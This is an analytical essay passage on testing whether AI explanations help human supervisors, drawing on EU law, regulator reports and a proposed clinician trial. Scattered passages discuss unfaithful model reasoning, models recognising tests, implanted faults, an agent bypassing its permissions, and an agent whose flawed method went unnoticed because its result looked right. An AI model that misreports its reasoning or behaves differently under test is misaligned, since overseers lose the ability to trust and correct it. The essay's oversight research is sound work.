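The researchers' post about the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, describes two limits to this reasoning. Most of the behaviours in the test are simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools might work better on more elaborate ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. Anthropic's safety reports also tend to use the tools to support statements about what a model believed, not about what would have changed its behaviour. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers says he had most expected the tools to help in other settings, but the result still made him consider them less reliable.

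But statements about beliefs often imply a counterfactual. The post gives the example of a claim that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them if it had thought this illegitimate, and the tools failed to help with claims of that kind. The post recommends treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. It also notes that most case studies in these reports don't compare the tool with reading the transcript, so nobody can tell how much the tool added.

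The defence shouldn't go much further. If supporters never count a tool's failures on checkable questions against it, on the grounds that its main purpose is something else, they have made it as unfalsifiable as Adler's psychology.

The objection also assumes that the supervisor has time and knows what to try. A clinician with a patient in front of her can't wait for ten experiments of 30 responses each, so a reliable prediction would be useful to her even though a rerun could in principle replace it. A technician investigating a repeated fault has the time but may not know which edit to make. Working that out seems to be the easier part. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case,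 each model included the published cause in its first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

If the technician can run the model, she can ask a language model to list possible causes of the unexpected behaviour and then test each one. Karvonen and colleagues investigated successfully with a cheaper model, for less than a tenth of what Opus costs.

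## Oversight in law and in use

A technician who can run a model can test an explanation of its decision for a few dollars. European law requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems and gives some of the people affected by them a right to an explanation, but it doesn't require anyone to test that explanation.

### What the AI Act requires

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and others because they are part of a product that existing safety laws regulate, such as a medical device. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, override the output and stop the system. She must also be able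 to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

Article 14 mentions tools for interpreting the output, but only as an example of what a supervisor may take into account. It doesn't require an explanation of each decision. If a developer adds a list of "main factors" to the heart-disease model's answer, Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to test whether changing those factors changes the answer. The Act requires developers to test the system itself, but a system can pass every accuracy test even if its explanations are false.

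A lawyer could argue that a false list breaches Article 14 anyway, because believing the list prevents a supervisor from interpreting the output correctly. Courts are unlikely to rule on this soon, because EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't require anyone to test it. The right applies only to systems that are high-risk because of their use, so a patient would probably not have it against a model that only diagnoses heart disease and counts as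 a medical device.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settles much of what that phrase means. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, but the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

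An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was inadequate. The agency told CK nothing more, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included the data the agency had used, its formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. With these, CK could recalculate her score. The expert also wanted the agency to supply scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

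The Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice whether CK was entitled to enough information to check if the decision had been based on what the agency told her. Otherwise, it argued, any company could give false information and the right to that information would be useless.

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the Viennese judges could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017, but the Court permits counterfactual explanations without requiring them. Its non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states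 that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

The Court gave a much weaker answer on checking explanations. It pointed out that people have a separate right to verify that their personal data are correct. That doesn't answer the Viennese court's question, because a company can have someone's correct address and date of birth and still give a false account of how it used them. The Court did rule that the agency must explain the difference if its real result differed from the one it sent CK.

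The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful, so a convincing but invented explanation would break the law. However, neither the judgment nor the two articles of the AI Act require anyone to check whether an explanation is invented.

A regulator could still test the explanation. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work. If the agency told CK that she would have passed with a different address, an authority could ask it to score her again with that address.

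### What regulators expect from explanations

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, doubts that explanations make people better supervisors. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists this idea among flawed assumptions about oversight. Explanations tend to describe how a system handles routine cases, but supervisors are most needed in cases the system can't handle. A coherent explanation can also make a faulty system look legitimate.

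The EDPS supports this with a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. The clinicians chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. The result fits the controlled studies of wrong advice, but it doesn't show that every kind of explanation would mislead. An explanation that correctly predicted when the system would fail might have helped.

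In the same paper, the EDPS still recommends that systems give supervisors a clear rationale for each decision, along with a confidence score. It doesn't describe how a supervisor would find out whether the rationale is true.

Financial regulators already require banks to show that they understand their models. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) review these rules in *Managing explanations*, a paper written for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, though the views are their own. Few of the rules mention explainability, but many implicitly require it. For example, a bank's directors must understand a model well enough to challenge it, and independent validators must judge whether its design is sound. The rules apply more strictly to riskier models, so the models that are hardest to explain have to meet the highest standards.

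Many banks buy models from other companies. In a UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from a third party. Regulators disagree about how to treat such models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a bought model unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it. American guidance lets banks rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing the output) and on comparisons with other models.

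Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that explanations can be plausible but unfaithful, that a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. They think a counterfactual can suit customers better than a technical explanation.

They suggest that regulators could allow a model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it clearly outperforms simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the model's outputs stay consistent under varying conditions. These tests can show that a model is stable without showing whether an explanation is correct. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of missed payments, then reruns her application with slightly different incomes and gets the same refusal each time. The bank still doesn't know whether missed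 payments were the reason, because it never changed them.

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, goes somewhat further. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it examines explainability in more depth when a firm has to justify decisions to clients, investors or auditors. This includes examining what drives the system's results or how the system behaves under different conditions. An examiner could compare the two to test whether the stated drivers predict the behaviour, although the paper doesn't describe FINMA doing this.

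Human oversight is another proposed safeguard for models that are hard to explain. This seems partly circular, because a supervisor needs to understand a model to oversee it, and the bank would be adding a supervisor because nobody understands the model well. Even without an explanation, a bank can compare the model's predictions with the loans that customers fail to repay, and withdraw the model if it does badly. But that evidence may take years to collect, and it won't help the loan officer who has to decide today whether to overrule a refusal.

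### When supervisors don't overrule the system

The EDPS also collected cases in which people were supposed to oversee an automated system and mostly didn't.

| System | What supervisors did | What the case leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Poland: sorted job seekers into three groups that received different support (2014–2019) | Advisers could override it, but had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some managers discouraged or banned overrides. | How many job seekers were in the wrong group |
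| Durham, England: rated suspects' risk of reoffending (from 2017) | Police officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating. | Whether they would have decided the same without it |
| Basque Country: rated the risk of severe violence by a partner (from 2010) | Judges and police often lacked the training to interpret the rating, and sometimes followed it uncritically. | Whether training would have improved their decisions |
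| Australia: calculated welfare debts, a scheme known as Robodebt (2016–2019) | Many employees processed debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. | Whether better information would have made any difference |

A better explanation might have helped the Basque judges, but it would have done little for a Polish adviser whose manager had banned overrides, except perhaps as evidence in a complaint. The Australian employees had the authority to stop a wrong notice, but their targets discouraged them from looking for one. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. Explanations can supply only one of them, knowledge, and in these cases power and intentions were often missing too. Laboratory experiments rarely show this, because participants have no manager and can choose any answer they like.

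These cases can't show how often oversight fails. They became known because something went wrong or because critics took an interest, and regulators seldom write about a clerk who corrects a mistake. It is also hard to tell deference from agreement. If a Durham officer and the tool both rated a suspect as high-risk, the officer may have followed the tool or reached the same view from the file.

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the European Data Protection Supervisor summarises, involved 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system, while a comparison group saw none. The researchers used two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The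 study didn't compare explanations, but it suggests that a compliance officer can't count on staff to act on evidence of discrimination just because an explanation reveals it.

Supervisors may also misunderstand their job. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, most people fell back on grading the tests themselves. One participant thought the switch to overseeing would have been easier if they had known more about the system. Two groups designed a screen without a button to accept or reject each grade, so that people wouldn't go back to grading.

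Participants' feelings about the students also influenced which errors they wanted to find. One participant looked for points the AI had awarded unjustly, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about lowering students' marks. Another looked for students who might fail because of the AI's mistakes, and had a better experience. People might therefore not act on an accurate warning that the AI grades too generously. The workshops identified themes from discussion but did not count the errors people caught, and no student's mark depended on the outcome.

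### The right answer by the wrong method

An AI agent is harder to oversee than a grader because it chooses and carries out a series of steps. Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. Data & Society, a research institute, published their study, *The Oversight Fallacy*, in July.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Its results were within the permitted margin of error, so the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. They discovered only when they reviewed its procedure that it had used one fly to represent them all, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed.

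A counterfactual could have exposed this without anyone reading the agent's records. Suppose five flies move at speeds of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, and the agent uses only the third. It reports 12, which is the true average. If a tester doubles that fly's speed to 24, the agent reports 24, but the true average is 14.4. The tester needs some luck or a suspicion about the method, because changing any other fly's speed would leave the agent's answer at 12, and that smaller error might fall within the margin.

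Another case shows how a reasonable check can miss an error. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Before trusting the labels, the lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. This is a real test, because it would fail if the legs didn't alternate, but it is very unlikely to catch labels that are off by one video frame. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. An agent that confuses the two can shift every label by one frame while the legs on the plot still alternate.

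Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

Asking the agent for a summary is quicker, but Passi and Singh consider an agent's own account a poor substitute for records that people can audit. It can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They call such accounts chains of thought, but the ones they describe are given after the task and are closer to self-explanations. They recommend a display that lets users click on part of the output to see the steps and reasoning behind it. This would make the records easier to search, but any reasoning it displayed would need testing as much as a summary does.

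The laboratory's scientists were evaluating agents, so they had time to investigate and a good idea of the correct method. A scientist who uses an agent to save time has less of both. The fly case shows that checking outputs can miss a bad method, but it doesn't show that this usually happens, because Passi and Singh don't report how many errors the team caught or missed.

### Developers who can't fully check the reasoning

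The companies that build language models have far better access to them than any hospital or bank, yet they also rely on explanations they can't fully verify. Developers read models' chains of thought, often with another model's help, to look for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's 2025 safety report, Anthropic stated that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Readers of the report therefore had no measurement of how far they could trust the reasoning, though it may have been faithful.

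In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. A supervisor who relies on reading the chain of thought can lose some oversight when the developer replaces a model, even if the new one gives better answers. Tests that change the input and rerun the model don't have this weakness, because they measure the model's behaviour.

### Real supervisors, unknown causes

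In the experiments on explanations, the researchers usually knew what would change the model's answer, but supervisors of real systems rarely know this. CK had an explanation that contradicted the decision but could not run the agency's model with different data. The Polish advisers could see a job seeker's category but not what would have changed it.

Even a record of supervisors' decisions can be hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital finds that its clinicians override the heart-disease model for 2 patients in every 100. The model may be right nearly every time, or the clinicians may have stopped checking its predictions. If the hospital then adds explanations and overrides fall to 1 in 100, the clinicians may have gained justified trust in the model or become easier to persuade, or the model may have improved in the meantime.

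## What a test with supervisors would have to include

To find out why overrides fell, the hospital would need to run an experiment in which it knows which of the model's answers are wrong and gives explanations to only some clinicians. Existing studies contain most elements of this design.

### Clinicians at their usual pace

The participants should be people who do the supervising in practice. According to Faas and colleagues, supervisors are typically experts in the subject, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or people trained to detect AI failures. For the heart-disease model, they would be the cardiologists who see its answers. The trial is still necessary when the participants are trained. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors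 they made with AI assistance.

Each cardiologist judges the cases of past patients whose diagnoses were confirmed by later examinations. The researchers therefore know when the model was wrong, and nobody's treatment depends on the trial. Participants get as much time per patient as they have in the clinic and can take the same actions: accept the model's answer, overrule it, order another examination or refer the case to a senior colleague. If the hospital normally requires a written reason for overruling the model, the trial should require one too, because the extra work may discourage cardiologists from overruling it.

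Participants may be less careful than usual with archived cases, because their decisions cannot harm a patient. A later stage in live use could check for this.

### Five groups

The researchers assign each cardiologist at random to one of five groups. All five see the patient's profile and the model's answer.

| Group | What it gets in addition | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | Shows how well clinicians do with the answer alone |
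| Self-explanation | The model's account of its answer | Shows whether that account helps |
| Another model's explanation | An account by a model that has studied several hundred of the heart-disease model's answers | Shows whether self-explanations contain anything an outside observer couldn't supply |
| False explanation | A convincing account that reruns have shown to be wrong | Shows whether the truth of an explanation makes a difference |
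| Rerun tool | A form for changing the profile and running the model again | Shows whether clinicians do better by testing the model themselves |

Each supervisor should be in only one group. A cardiologist who learned from the rerun tool that age changes the answer would still know this when she read the self-explanations.

The false explanations need the most preparation. A language model could write medically sound paragraphs like the one about the younger man's normal readings, and the researchers would use reruns to confirm that each one is false. The paragraphs should match the self-explanations in length and tone. If clinicians do equally well with both, any benefit comes from having something to read. Colin and colleagues used irrelevant heatmaps in a similar way.

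Giving this group false explanations also raises an ethical problem, because it deceives the participants. The researchers could warn everyone in advance that some explanations may be wrong, but participants would then be more suspicious than they are at work. The researchers must at least tell this group about the deception afterwards, and they can't use false explanations in the care of real patients.

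Before the main part, every participant should also judge some patients without the model. Otherwise nobody will know whether the clinicians would do better without it.

### Faults that the model really makes

A good model makes few mistakes, so the researchers have to add wrong answers. Reversing correct answers is the easy way to do this, but the model would then have to explain answers it never gave, and the trial would no longer test self-explanations.

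The hospital's archive will contain some patients whom the model misdiagnosed. The researchers can also build a fault into a copy of the model, for example by training it to answer yes for everyone over 60, and collect its answers and explanations. They then know the cause of each error, which they usually don't with natural faults. However, *Would this change your answer?* cites evidence that results for implanted faults vary considerably with the training method, so the trial should report natural and implanted faults separately.

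The new cases on which clinicians predict the model's decisions should come from real records, as they did in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues. Whoever writes or selects the explanations must not have seen these cases, or they could choose explanations that happen to cover them. A compliance officer would also need some pairs of cases that differ only in age.

### Results that would count as failure

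The researchers should record their predictions before the trial starts. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) warns that people can in hindsight justify any approach to oversight as the best possible one.

One could predict that clinicians will catch a share of wrong answers at least 10 percentage points higher when they see self-explanations. As with the claim about age, the prediction fails if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 10 points. With the sample size calculated below, the interval extends about 7 points in each direction, so a measured gain of 2 points would refute the prediction, while a gain of 5 points would not settle it.

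The researchers also need a limit for harm, such as a rise of no more than 3 percentage points in the share of correct answers that clinicians overturn. They have to decide how to score a referral to a colleague, which could count as catching the error if the AI's answer is wrong. They need to count referrals on correct answers separately, because these take time but are much less serious than a wrong diagnosis.

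### Why predicting the model is not enough

An explanation can do well in a prediction test and still be the wrong one to give a supervisor. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed online participants 24 photos of meals. Some participants did a proxy task (an artificial stand-in for the real one), predicting whether a simulated AI system would judge that fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Others did the real task, judging the fat content themselves with the system's recommendation in front of them.

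The system was right about 75% of the meals. Its explanation was either a set of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised, and everyone who got explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the system** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Participants who trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| **Judging the meal** | | |
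| Correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Participants who trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |

People made equally accurate predictions with either explanation, but people caught far more of the system's errors when they saw similar meals. Those doing the real task also trusted the other explanation more, even though they caught fewer errors with it.

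Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people can't predict a system without studying its explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip the explanation and follow the recommendation. They suspect many did so when reading the list of ingredients took more effort.

Explanations improved people's accuracy overall. People were right 46% of the time without the system, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations, which was no better than the system alone. Only 65 people saw explanations in the real task, and they were not nutritionists. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

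In the heart-disease trial, the cardiologists should therefore make all their decisions about patients before anyone asks them to predict the model's output. If they had to make a prediction for every patient first, they would read the explanations more closely than they do in the clinic. Asking them to think aloud could have the same effect. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task, most preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as did the people who had only made predictions.

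### Better judgement or more suspicion?

If one group of supervisors overrules more wrong answers than another, it may be better at recognising them, or it may just overrule the model more often overall. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Wixted (2026) explains in *Signal Detection Theory* that it applies whenever people have to judge from noisy evidence. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it to study how people detect an AI system's errors.

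Suppose each of the model's answers gives a cardiologist a certain amount of doubt. Wrong answers cause more doubt on average than right ones, but some right answers cause more doubt than some wrong ones. She overrules the model whenever her doubt exceeds some threshold. Her sensitivity is how far apart the two averages are, and her response bias depends on where she puts the threshold.

Researchers can estimate both from the share of wrong answers she overrules, H, and the share of correct answers she overrules, F:

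d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A sensitivity d′ of 0 means the supervisor overrules the model's correct and wrong answers at the same rate. The higher her criterion c, the more evidence she needs before she overrules the model.

The hypothetical clinician described earlier made 75 correct decisions about 100 patients without explanations and 80 with them. The last row of the table adds a better explanation for comparison.

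| | Wrong answers overruled (of 20) | Correct answers overruled (of 80) | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 15 | 75 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Reassuring explanation | 4 | 4 | 80 | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| Informative explanation | 16 | 8 | 88 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

The reassuring explanation made her slightly worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Her accuracy still rose, because she overruled the model less often and the model was usually right.

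Benk and Miller (2026) show in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* that an AI system can shift people's thresholds without a visible change in accuracy. They asked 290 people whether a given theme connected some of the words in a set of 16, and compared working without AI to four designs that used GPT-4 outputs, which were right 70% of the time.

The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the five groups. But people who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without AI, with a criterion 0.19 lower. When the recommendation came with an explanation, the criterion was 0.34 lower. (Here a hit meant recognising a real theme, so the criterion measures willingness to say yes, not willingness to overrule the AI.)

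One of the designs gave people evidence to explore but no recommendation, much as Miller's evaluative AI would. People who used it had a criterion close to that of people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds over each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation, and were not significantly more accurate. People who knew more about word puzzles were more sensitive, but their knowledge did not affect their criterion. The participants were lay people solving these puzzles, so a trial would have to test whether the same is true of cardiologists.

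Explanations could also make supervisors more likely to reject an AI system's work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studied language models as overseers, describes two possible effects of a long record of an AI system's steps. A record that looks rigorous may make errors harder to spot, which would lower sensitivity. Each added step also gives the overseer something else to doubt, so it may reject more correct work without getting any worse at spotting errors.

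The same measures work for unfair answers, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. For example, every answer that changes with age is a fault if age must not affect the diagnosis at all, but only some of those answers are faults if the model may give age as much weight as the medical evidence supports.

The calculation has no finite result when a cardiologist catches every wrong answer, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases. Catching 5 of 5 wrong answers then counts as 92% and catching 20 of 20 counts as 98%, so every participant should see the same number of wrong answers.

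### Confidence and time

The trial should report five results for each group:

- how accurately clinicians predict the model
- how many wrong answers they catch
- how many correct answers they overturn
- how well their confidence matches their accuracy
- how long they take

A combined score could hide a serious loss on one of these behind gains on the others.

To measure confidence, the researchers could adapt a scale from *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of people who check the matches made by face recognition software. Participants rated each pair of faces from −3 (absolutely certain that the faces belonged to different people) to 3 (absolutely certain that they belonged to the same person). A cardiologist could use a similar scale to rate how sure she is that the model is wrong. The researchers could then calculate her sensitivity at the threshold she used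 and at every other threshold on the scale.

A 2025 paper, also called *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguishes two ways an AI system's confidence can be accurate, and the distinction also applies to people. A cardiologist is well calibrated if she is right about 80% of the time when she is 80% sure. But if she is 80% sure about every patient and right about 80% of them, her confidence doesn't show which patients she should check again. For that, she has to be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong.

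Time matters most for the rerun tool. If the group using it catches more wrong answers but takes twice as long, the hospital should ask how many the other clinicians would have caught with the same amount of time. The trial could test this by giving some members of the first group extra time.

### How many cardiologists?

Suppose clinicians without explanations catch 70% of wrong answers, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 80%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations on the bell curve, so the number of judgements each group needs is

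n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

This assumes that the judgements are independent, as they would be if 290 cardiologists each judged one wrong answer. Twenty judgements by the same person contain less information, because a careful cardiologist will tend to do well on all of them. The researchers have to multiply the number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With 20 judgements and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 570 judgements, which means 29 people, and the whole trial needs 145.

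The correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot study, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Correlation | Judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 566 | 29 |
| 0.10 | 841 | 43 |
| 0.20 | 1,392 | 70 |

Comparing four groups with the group that gets no explanation also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. A simple correction divides the 5% risk allowed for each comparison by four, which raises the number of people needed from 29 per group to 41, or 205 across the five groups.

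If every participant judged the same 20 wrong answers, an explanation might succeed only because it suited those 20 patients. The researchers should therefore draw different patients for different participants and use a mixed-effects model that allows for variation among both patients and participants. Benk and Miller used mixed-effects models to account for repeated judgements by the same people.

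All these figures count only wrong answers. If the model is wrong about 5% of patients, the researchers need 5,800 patients to collect 290 wrong answers. A cardiologist would have to judge 400 patients to see 20 wrong answers, which would take more than 13 hours at two minutes per patient. If each person judged only 40 patients, two of them with wrong answers, the work would take 80 minutes, but each group would need 153 people.

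With 20 wrong answers among 100 patients, the work takes less than three and a half hours, and 29 people per group are enough again. But so many errors could make the cardiologists more alert than they are at work. The researchers could spread the cases over several weeks and give some participants the real error rate of 5%. That smaller group could show whether people become much less alert when errors are rare, though not whether explanations help.

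### What would remain uncertain

A test can produce a good average result and still miss rare failures. Suppose no explanation led a cardiologist into a dangerous mistake in 580 judgements. Even if the judgements were independent, the true rate could be about 0.5%, because the upper limit of a 95% interval after n trials without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ n. Across 100,000 patients a year, that would be about 500 dangerous mistakes. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Researchers could look for the worst cases separately by having language models search thousands of profiles for explanations that fail, then showing those explanations to clinicians.

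The model may also behave differently during a trial. In rare cases, Mayne and colleagues saw signs that a model had recognised a test. Using real records in the hospital's normal format would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

The models in their experiments also had no clear reason to misreport how they decided, so the experiments don't show whether the results would hold for a model that had one. A developer might accidentally create such a reason by training the heart-disease model to write explanations that cardiologists approve of.

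Some causes lie outside the input, where neither the rerun tool nor the researchers can change them. *Would this change your answer?* describes a published case in which a model kept giving a wrong answer although its reasoning had reached the right one. The explanation was that it had memorised the problem with a wrong answer during training. If a tester changed the numbers in the problem and the error disappeared, that would fit this explanation. But she can't remove the memory by editing the prompt, so other explanations would remain possible.

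### Repeating the test after an update

A trial's results apply to the version of the model that the researchers tested. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* reports that people's ability to notice false matches in face recognition depends on the algorithm and its security settings. An update to the heart-disease model could replace obvious mistakes with subtle ones, and the cardiologists might then catch fewer of them even if the model made fewer mistakes overall.

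Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways for a regulator to check whether human oversight meets the law. A checklist is cheap and might ask whether staff have had training and whether there is a stop button, but a hospital could tick every box while its clinicians miss most of the model's errors. An empirical test has supervisors oversee the system for a set period and measures whether they detect bad outputs and intervene correctly. This shows how well oversight works, but it takes money and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace. One solution they suggest is to start with a checklist and run an empirical test if the answers aren't clear enough. They also discuss how often such tests should be repeated, since changes of staff may matter as well as changes to the system.

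Few hospitals could recruit 145 cardiologists, so the developer could run the full trial and each hospital could run a smaller check with its own staff after a major update. If 10 cardiologists each judged 20 wrong answers, with the same correlation of 0.05, the hospital could estimate the share of the model's errors they catch to within about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a drop from 75% to 50%, but not to compare two explanations.
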